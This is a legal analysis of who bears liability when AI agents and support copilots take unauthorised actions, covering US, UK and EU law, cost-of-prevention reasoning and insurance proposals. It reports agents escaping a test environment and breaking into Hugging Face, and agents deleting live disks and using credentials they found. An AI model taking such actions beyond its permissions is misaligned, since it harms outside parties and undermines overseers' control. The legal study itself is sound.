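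The proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, allowing individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government to sue developers over defects. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

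### The lawsuits of 2026

Two California lawsuits concern agents that damaged someone else's systems, but neither will establish the value of lost data. Both arose after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were doing hacking exercises, so the facts differ greatly from those of a support case.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group wants court orders, not damages, and claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing others about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not sued. OpenAI could therefore win by arguing that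 this group suffered no suitable injury, and the court would not decide who is liable for an agent's actions.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the state likens the company's conduct to a public nuisance and wants changes to its practices as well as financial penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state had singled the company out for a problem that other AI companies share.

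The state's case could still help private claimants prove what a developer knew. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the state proves this, OpenAI would find it hard to argue in later cases that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

### The customer's own customers

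The customer's own customers can lose money too. Suppose a copilot wipes the bookings of a company that serves 400 restaurants, and each restaurant loses $1,500 in profit over a weekend, for a total of $600,000. Each restaurant can claim against the booking company if their contract allows it, though that contract probably has its own liability cap. The booking company can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the copilot acted autonomously, because it used the copilot.

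The restaurants would find it harder to sue the provider. Their loss is purely financial, and the bookings were in the booking company's system. In England their claim would probably fail unless the provider had taken on responsibility to them directly. They might be able to enforce the support contract under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 if the contract was meant to benefit them, but commercial contracts often exclude that right.

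They have a better chance in California. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979), a contractor was slow to finish work on an airport building, and a restaurant there lost business. The state's Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor even though they had no contract, partly because the work was intended to benefit the restaurant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims by local businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents away. The 400 restaurants' claim falls between these two cases. The provider was paid to keep their bookings working, but it may not have known any of them by name.

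After a faulty update from the software supplier CrowdStrike grounded flights, airline passengers sued the company over their delays and expenses. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2025 because a federal law on airline services blocked the claims. That ground is specific to airlines, so the decision gives little guidance on claims by diners or shoppers.

Outsiders who suffer physical harm have a much stronger claim. If a copilot disabled a hospital's alarms and a patient was injured, the financial-loss rule would not apply, and the patient could sue the hospital and perhaps the provider. In the EU, a family whose private photos disappeared could claim against the copilot's maker, even if the family had never heard of the copilot. The storage company that chose the copilot could not use the same rules to recover its own losses.

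## Does an unauthorised action break computer-misuse, data-protection or resilience law?

If a copilot deletes a disk nobody mentioned, probably no one is guilty of computer misuse, because those offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Data-protection law is much easier to break by accident. If the disk held personal data, the retailer may have 72 hours to notify a regulator, whoever was at fault. A bank may have only four hours to report the incident once it has classified it as major.

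### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States, and it covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply to a copilot:

| Offence | What the person did | Result, and mental state required for it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access | Obtained information; no intent to damage needed |
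| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program or command | Intentionally caused damage without authorisation |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Recklessly caused damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Caused damage and loss; no mental state needed |

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so deleting a live disk qualifies. But the last two offences apply only to outsiders with no authorisation at all, not to someone who exceeded the access they had. The retailer gave its provider access, so a prosecutor would have to use the second offence and prove that somebody intended the damage.

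A valid credential is no defence to that charge. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT administrator deleted more than 600 of his employer's files and disabled its backups shortly before resigning. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his employer had never authorised this damage. A technician who deliberately wiped a client's disk could face the same charge, but nobody at the retailer's provider meant to cause harm.

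The Supreme Court narrowed the first offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they use a permitted area for a bad reason. That favours a provider whose copilot stayed within its role. The Court didn't decide whether a contract or policy can put an area off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. So a copilot might still exceed authorised access by opening a payroll folder that a contract bars it from, even if its role can open the folder.

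### Found credentials and other people's systems

Someone can use a valid password and still lack authorisation. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm used a current employee's password to get into the firm's database. She had shared it willingly, but the firm had revoked their access, and the appeals court held that they had entered without authorisation.

The question is harder when an agent finds a token in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did, because the token may belong to the customer that set the agent to work. That customer has let the agent into some of its systems, so a court would have to decide whether the permission extended to the system that the token gave access to.

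Authorisation is easier to decide when the copilot enters a third party's system. If the retailer's copilot finds an old password for the payment company's internal servers and logs in to look for the fault, the access is clearly unauthorised. The payment company never agreed to it, and neither the retailer nor the provider can agree on its behalf. A prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended the access.

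### Whose intent counts when software chose the step?

The law treats the copilot as a tool, so its intent doesn't count, and no court has decided how to establish intent when software selected the action. In a law firm alert, *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed machines. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a carmaker's remote update had caused unintended damage to go ahead.

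This argument overlooks that section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send the update. A provider whose copilot strays into a stranger's server made no such choice. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the CFAA probably doesn't cover the break-ins by AI models during testing, partly because no human decided to break in.

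In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer had known when writing the software. That worked because the program did exactly what its code specified. The approach is harder to apply to a copilot, because the people who write its instructions don't know which commands it will run.

Intent can also arise later. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures was liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. If the payment company emails the provider on Monday to report the copilot's logins, and the provider leaves the copilot running until Friday, the provider will struggle to argue that Thursday's login was unintended. An engineer who approves a login will have similar difficulty if the prompt clearly names another company's system.

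An executive order of June 2026 also gives federal prosecutors more reason to test these questions. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they relaxed any safeguard and who approved it. That is sensible, although the record would also show which risks the company knew about.

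### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may want an AI agent to enter a website whose owner has forbidden it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has not yet settled whose consent matters, though it looked likely to.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there, in their own Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures*, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected.

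The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The browser runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, the court didn't need to decide whether the user's consent outweighed Amazon's refusal.

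Amazon asked for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry group supported the request and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court because the ruling concerned only a temporary order.

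This offers little reassurance to the provider of a support copilot. Many copilots run on the provider's servers and send commands straight to the system under repair, which looks much more like access by the provider. Smith expressly left open whether an AI company could control its agent closely enough to be the one gaining access, and it also left tort claims open.

The ruling could also expose customers to liability. If the user of an agent is the one who accesses a computer, a customer that runs its own copilot may itself have accessed the payment company's servers. It would still have the defence that it didn't intend to access them.

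### Could the retailer sue under these laws?

Anyone who suffers at least $5,000 of loss in a year from a CFAA violation can generally sue, and the Act defines loss broadly enough to include revenue lost because of an interruption in service and the cost of restoring data. All $400,000 of the retailer's loss might therefore count, whereas negligence law would probably exclude much of it. But the retailer would first have to prove a violation, and it can't show that anyone intended one.

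The Act also bars civil claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. The retailer would most naturally complain that the company that built the copilot should have added a confirmation step before deletions. That complaint alleges negligent design, so it belongs in tort. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under the CFAA on the ground that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is a test for negligence, so the Act would probably bar that claim too.

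California's own computer-misuse law may suit the retailer better. One of its offences covers a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission" deletes data, and the data's owner can sue. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit read similar wording in the same law as requiring the access to be knowing but not unauthorised. The provider knowingly accessed the retailer's systems, and it had no permission to delete the disk. It would reply that it didn't know its copilot would delete anything, and that the law was meant for people who tamper with data on purpose. No court appears to have ruled on that argument in a case involving an AI agent. A retailer in California should at least plead the claim.

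### Legal action over the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside people or organisations in ways their operators never intended (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

No criminal charges appear to have followed by early December. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

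California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on both public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law. Smalley reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost. An unfair competition claim doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in, which is probably part of why the state chose it.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is closer to this report's idea of authority. Under section 17, an act is unauthorised if the person who does it, or causes it, isn't responsible for the computer and lacks consent *to that act* from someone who is. Having a role that allows deletions therefore doesn't necessarily mean having consent to a particular deletion.

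English courts have read consent narrowly. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords held that an American Express analyst's permission to view some customers' accounts did not authorise her to view others of the same kind. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to emails sent to disrupt its system.

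The Act still requires a guilty mind. Section 1 covers unauthorised access, and the offender must intend to get access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data, and carries up to ten years in prison. The offender must know the act is unauthorised and either intend the impairment or be reckless about it.

Suppose a technician knows that a client's contract forbids deletions but approves one anyway, without checking whether the disk is in use. This could be enough for section 3, because the technician knows the act is unauthorised and is reckless about the result. In the US, a prosecutor would have to prove that the technician intended to cause damage. If the copilot instead deleted the disk at night in autonomous mode, probably nobody committed the section 3 offence, because nobody knew about the deletion.

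Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the Computer Misuse Act may not cover someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a system that later causes harm. Alston & Bird (2026) already treat autonomous hacking by agents as inevitable. But knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is far from knowing that a particular act is unauthorised, so Parliament would probably have to close the gap.

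### Accidental deletion under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure, so a breach can occur without a hacker. Guidance from the EU's data-protection regulators also counts a temporary loss of access, unless it was planned. The UK has kept nearly identical rules.

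The retailer is the controller of its shoppers' records because it decides why and how to use them. The provider is normally a processor because it handles them on the retailer's behalf. The provider must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay. The retailer must then notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, the retailer must usually tell them too.

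Suppose the retailer's disk holds the names, addresses and orders of 20,000 shoppers in the EU. The copilot deletes it at 2 a.m. on Monday, and the provider notices at 9 a.m. and phones the retailer at 11 a.m. The retailer's 72 hours to notify the regulator run out at 11 a.m. on Thursday. If it restores everything from a backup on Monday afternoon, it may decide that the risk is negligible and only record the breach internally. If refund requests are permanently lost, it should notify the regulator. Losing a disk that held only product photographs would fall outside the GDPR, even if the loss cost just as much.

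The retailer and the provider must both have appropriate security, including a way to restore data promptly after an incident, but a breach doesn't automatically mean that either broke the law. A regulator would want to know why the copilot could delete a live disk on its own, and when anyone last tested the backups.

### Does an autonomous step follow "documented instructions"?

Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, apart from some legal exceptions. The instructions needn't list every command. A support contract, a ticket and the copilot's settings can together document what the retailer wants, and the provider can choose ordinary technical methods.

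An instruction to "fix the slow checkout" covers searching error logs that contain a few shoppers' names but not destroying 20,000 order records, as would also be the case in agency law. The provider could argue that autonomous mode was a standing instruction, and the argument would have some force if the retailer had chosen that mode knowing it allowed deletions. But a setting that merely makes a deletion possible isn't an instruction to delete. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate the data an agent may reach from the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Instructions to a provider should address each of these separately, because most data-processing agreements describe only the data and the general purpose.

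A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's full duties. One mistaken deletion probably doesn't make the provider a controller, since the copilot was still working on the retailer's task. The provider would become one if it copied the order records to improve its copilot for other clients.

The retailer may still be responsible for an action it didn't want. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian COVID-19 app, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does. The exceptions include cases where the processor acted for its own purposes, or in a way the controller can't reasonably be considered to have agreed to. The deletion of the disk arguably fits the second exception, but that wouldn't excuse the retailer's own failings, such as granting the copilot too broad a role. A fine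 also requires intent or negligence, so the regulator would have to show that someone other than the copilot was at fault.

### Who can claim compensation under Article 82?

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by an infringement of the regulation. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties as a processor or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The deletion could meet both conditions. If the retailer and the provider are both responsible, a shopper can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

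If 400 shoppers each permanently lost a €40 refund because of the deletion, they could claim €16,000 in total. The provider's $60,000 liability cap wouldn't bind them, since they never agreed to it. They would have to prove actual harm, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that an infringement alone isn't enough. Shoppers who were merely annoyed that their order history had vanished might get no compensation.

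In 2024 the court also ruled that a controller can't escape liability simply by showing that a staff member ignored its instructions. The case concerned a legal publisher that kept sending advertising to a German lawyer after he had objected. A provider that says its copilot ignored its instructions has an even weaker excuse, since it chose and configured the copilot.

Article 82 won't help the retailer recover most of its own loss. It protects people against harm from the mishandling of their data, so it isn't an obvious way to claim $310,000 of lost sales.

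### Why regulated customers stay answerable

Some customers are legally required to keep their systems running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, makes a firm "fully responsible" for its compliance at all times, even when a technology supplier does the work. If a copilot causes an outage at a bank, the bank may recover money from the copilot's provider under the contract, but it is still responsible to its supervisor for the outage.

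A bank cannot pass this duty on, because depositors would then depend on a supplier that the supervisor might never have examined. The bank also chooses the supplier, sets the copilot's permissions and decides whether to use autonomous mode. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the sector, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors now oversee these suppliers directly, but the banks' own duties stay the same.

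DORA also requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. A bank might satisfy this with advance approval for a narrow, well-tested action, such as restarting one kind of server. It would find it much harder to defend a general autonomous mode in which nobody knows beforehand what the copilot will change. The bank's contract with the supplier must also include terms such as help during an incident and, if the service supports an important function, audit rights.

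The NIS2 Directive sets broader cybersecurity duties for sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Covered organisations must manage risks from their suppliers, and the organisations' senior managers must approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures. National laws put the directive into effect, so the details vary by country.

NIS2 usually doesn't cover a retailer that sells its own goods, but it may cover the retailer's provider. The directive applies to managed service providers of medium size and above, roughly those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. The provider in the earlier example earns $3 million a year from its 50 clients, so if it has only 20 staff, it is probably too small to be covered. A competitor large enough to be covered would have to secure its own operations and report serious incidents itself.

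None of the reporting duties depends on an attack:

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach | More details as they emerge |
| NIS2 | The covered organisation, for a significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report about a month later |
| DORA | The financial firm, for a major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report within a month of the update |

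A hospital that loses patient records to a copilot may have to report under both the GDPR and NIS2. The reporting deadlines are a further reason to require prompt notice in the support contract. If a provider takes two days to tell a bank that its copilot deleted something, the bank can still report on time because the deadline runs from when the bank found out, but its supervisor may well ask why the bank took two days to notice.

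### Does the EU AI Act reach a support copilot?

The EU AI Act places few duties on most support copilots. Its main duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Fixing a shop's checkout isn't on the list of high-risk uses, even if the copilot can destroy the shop's data.

The closest category is AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, which includes critical digital infrastructure. Under the Act's recitals, such components protect physical infrastructure, or people and property. Fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres are one example, but components used solely for cybersecurity don't count. A copilot that ran those fire alarms could fall into the category, and so might one whose job was to keep a water company's pressure monitoring working, but one that restarts web servers in the same building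 normally wouldn't.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The rules for uses on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. An organisation that uses a high-risk copilot will then have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the copilot if it presents a serious risk.

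Two other sets of duties already apply. Since August 2026, systems designed to interact directly with people must make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. An engineer who opens a product called an AI agent already knows this, but a client's employee who gets an email from it may not. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, such as giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

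The documentation could help a provider understand a model's limits before giving it a client's credentials. But the Act doesn't let the retailer claim compensation for its disk, and the loss of one shop's orders is unlikely to be serious enough for the developer to report.

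## How should responsibility be divided?

The rules described so far leave the retailer with most of its $400,000 loss. A common test for judging that result assigns the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in a 1970 book on accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, describes such parties as the ones who can reduce losses most cost-efficiently. Calabresi's test can place a loss even on a party that wasn't careless under Learned Hand's formula, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to look for cheap precautions.

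### Applying the test to the retailer

Suppose the copilot has a 1 in 500 chance each year of deleting a disk that is in use. The expected loss is $400,000 ÷ 500, or $800 a year. This risk is lower than the chance of about 1 in 83 implied by the earlier example of a provider with 50 clients. The provider could add a confirmation step before deletions for $150 a year per customer, and the retailer could keep separate backups for $500. Assume for now that either precaution would prevent the whole loss.

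| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| The provider adds a confirmation step | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| The retailer keeps backups | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Both | $650 | $0 | $650 |

The provider can prevent the loss most cheaply, so it is liable under the test and would spend $150 to avoid an expected loss of $800. If the retailer were liable instead, it would sensibly buy the backups, and the two firms together would spend $350 a year more than necessary.

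In principle the retailer could offer the provider $200 to add the step, and then it would hardly matter who was liable. Two firms that negotiate a contract can do this, but a customer that clicks through standard terms usually can't, and may not know that the step is available.

A liability cap can remove a provider's financial reason to add the step. Under the $60,000 cap in the retailer's contract, wrongful deletions cost the provider an average of $120 a year. That is less than the $150 cost of the step, so a provider that considered only its own liability would leave it out. The step would save the provider money only if the cap exceeded $75,000.

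### When the answer changes

Backups often prevent only part of a loss, because they restore the data but not the sales missed in the meantime. If the retailer's $500 backups prevented 60% of the loss, $320 of expected loss would remain. The total would be $820, which is more than the $800 expected loss without backups. For this risk alone, backups are worth buying only if they prevent more than 62.5% of the loss, so the case for making the provider pay is stronger when backups are weak.

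But the retailer needs backups anyway, to protect against fire, ransomware and staff mistakes. If those risks already justify $400 of the $500, protection against the copilot costs only another $100. If the backups work fully, the retailer can now prevent the harm most cheaply.

The confirmation step may also be less effective than assumed in the table. In the flight simulation described earlier, students followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time. If engineers did no better, the step would stop only 35% of bad deletions, and the total cost would rise to $150 + $520, or $670. Fully effective backups would then have the lower total cost.

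If the retailer had switched the confirmation off because the prompts annoyed its engineers, it could have prevented the loss by switching it back on. The test would then shift the loss to the retailer, provided that the retailer had made a real choice. An Azure customer whose response plan was in autonomous mode by default made no such choice, and Microsoft could change that default for every customer at once. Even when the customer did choose, the provider may have another cheap precaution available. In the earlier example, keeping the deleted disk for two more days would have cost about $5.

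A court will rarely have figures this neat, so the test is probably more useful for writing contracts and general rules than for settling a single dispute.

### Should the customer who granted the access pay?

The large cloud companies' standard terms already put most of the loss on the customer, and there is a reasonable argument for this. The retailer knows which data it must not lose and what an hour of downtime costs, and it can narrow the copilot's role before the work starts. A customer that expected full compensation might also neglect its backups.

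*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) makes a related proposal for criminal law, that users be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. After PocketOS and the other publicised deletions, a customer can hardly claim never to have heard of an agent deleting a database.

Still, a customer that knows about the general risk may have no way to judge its own copilot. At the rate assumed earlier, the retailer would see one out-of-scope action about every four years, while its provider would see about 12 a year. The retailer also can't always avoid the risk by withholding access, because a copilot that repairs storage faults needs some control over storage. And if the customer always pays, the provider has little financial reason to add the $150 step.

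### The case for making the provider pay

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for making the company behind an AI system bear all of the system's fault, without fully committing to it. One argument compares the system to an employee. An employer that is liable for an employee's wrong takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. If the same rule covered copilots, a provider couldn't reduce its liability by replacing a technician with software and then blaming the software's "autonomy". The other argument treats the system as a product. In a 1944 California case, Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its buyers. A provider can do the same. Even without the confirmation step, $800 is only 1.3% of the retailer's $60,000 fee.

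Some scholars would make this liability strict. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable rule because advanced AI so thoroughly undermines the ordinary assumptions of agency law.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens if jurors have to divide the fault themselves. They gave each of 199 people in the US two of four invented cases. In one case, which is very close to the retailer's, a restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop and asks it to fix his slow website. The server is full, and the system deletes business data without checking with anyone.

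About 36% of the participants put some of the blame on the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, participants shifted part of its share to the victim, the user or both. Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share. In a different case, one participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%, which would cost the victim $60,000 on a $400,000 claim.

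The participants were paid online workers with university degrees, and they didn't deliberate as a real jury would. The shopkeeper had also ignored two reminders about free backups, so the cheapest-preventer test would put some of the loss on him. But his conduct was the same in both rounds, so it can't explain why anyone would raise his share in the second.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow remedy. If a business deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, the victim could collect the whole award from that business, minus only the victim's own share of the fault. The business would then have to seek repayment from the others at fault. This would help a retailer whose provider was solvent but whose software supplier was not.

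The main weakness of provider liability is that the provider would also pay for risks only the customer controls, such as unlabelled disks. Reducing the damages to reflect the customer's fault solves much of this problem, though the mock-jury results suggest that jurors may reduce them too much.

### How much should the model developer pay?

A single improvement by a model developer can reach every customer. Suppose the developer spends $5 million on training that halves the risk of a wrongful deletion for 100,000 customers like the retailer. The training costs $50 per customer and reduces each customer's expected loss by $400. No provider could match this by adjusting its own instructions.

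*Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing fault through AI systems, argues that a developer whose design creates a risk shouldn't escape liability by treating the system's action as an independent cause. If the design prevents users from seeing what the system is doing, the developer also can't blame them for not stepping in. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes scholars who would add claims for unjust enrichment, which take away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense. Such a claim would recover little for the retailer, because the developer's profit from one customer's copilot is probably tiny compared with $400,000.

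The developer doesn't choose the copilot's role, though, and doesn't know about the retailer's disk. Qu and colleagues' benchmark showed that the software around the model also matters a great deal. If the developer paid for every out-of-scope action, providers would have less reason to build safer products. Even *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, which favours strict and exclusive liability for developers, would limit it to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

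A more sensible arrangement is for the provider to compensate the customer and then recover a share from the developer if the model ignored clear limits. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and the companies that deploy their models to set these shares by contract. Microsoft can negotiate such a contract, but a managed service provider with 50 clients will mostly have to accept the terms it is offered, so it may need a legal right to recover the developer's share.

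### Should liability follow the decision?

Another approach is to find the decision that caused the loss and hold whoever controlled it liable. Yao's framework, described earlier, does this by examining the interaction log step by step. This seems fair, because a retailer that switched off a prompt would pay for that choice, and a provider that gave its copilot unnecessary delete permissions would pay for its own. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions applies a version of this approach to certain discrimination cases. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

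The drawback is the cost of proof. The parties to a $90,000 claim could spend much of that amount on experts who argue over a few thousand lines of logs. Sometimes there is no decision to find, because the deletion resulted from a default setting that nobody had looked at.

Yao concedes that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is unavailable, but argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. This suggests a workable compromise in which the provider pays unless it can prove from the log that the customer made the relevant decision, and pays less if both contributed. That puts the burden of proof on the party that usually has the records.

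### Compulsory insurance or a posted stake

None of these rules helps a customer whose provider can't pay. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators require a minimum level of insurance and that insurers charge more for agents that act more independently. It predicts that insurers would reward safer agents, much as car insurers once promoted airbags.

This works only if insurers can tell a safe copilot from a dangerous one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that most legal proposals leave out the model an insurer needs to estimate expected losses from an agent's behaviour. Current underwriting doesn't inspire much confidence either. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five surveyed businesses reported a mature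 system for governing autonomous agents. If an insurer charges $800 whether or not the provider has a confirmation step, the provider saves nothing on its premium by adding one.

A provider could instead deposit its own money to back specific promises, such as taking no destructive action without permission. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, holds the deposit. Software around the agent logs each tool call and approval. After every entry, it sends the customer a signed digital fingerprint of the log, so the customer can detect later changes.

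To make a claim, the customer posts a small bond. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a broken promise, doesn't match the fingerprints or never arrives, the customer gets a fixed payment.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded approvals and other security information as structured data instead of leaving them in ordinary conversation. With structured data, the false-positive rate was 7.4%, so a customer with 240 clean cases a year would get about 18 false positives, each a chance to claim money it wasn't owed.

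Another problem is that the payment is fixed, while breaking the same promise might destroy a $400,000 database or an empty test disk. A deposit large enough to cover the retailer's loss would tie up 13% of the provider's annual revenue. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software properly. A deposit is therefore better suited to quick, partial compensation, but any support contract could adopt the practice of giving the customer proof of what the log contained.

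### What Singapore and NIST recommend

Singapore has the more detailed official guidance on roles, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. The current version, 1.5, was published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. The government's announcement of the first version, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework, which isn't legislation, as guidance for organisations.

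Under the framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor the agent, and security teams set baseline protections. IMDA advises organisations to define each outside supplier's obligations in its contract and to ask for logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide adequate controls, the organisation should consider limiting what it uses the agent for. People should approve irreversible actions such as permanent deletions, and the system should refuse by default when no supervisor can be reached. Default refusal would have saved the retailer's disk at 3 a.m. The framework doesn't determine who compensates whom.

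It also isn't always clear who the deployer is. A retailer that sets up a cloud company's agent is the deployer in Singapore's terms, but if it hires a managed service provider, it could argue that the provider is. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the deployer is the company that built and runs the AI system. Darapaneni and colleagues tie a deployer's responsibility to its power to configure, constrain and terminate the agent, but a cloud company and its customer may share that power. People who agree that the deployer should pay can therefore still disagree about which party that is.

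The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage and working on a narrower problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), its draft concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions. These include how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link tamper-proof logs to a human authorisation.

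The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which nobody would be legally required to follow.

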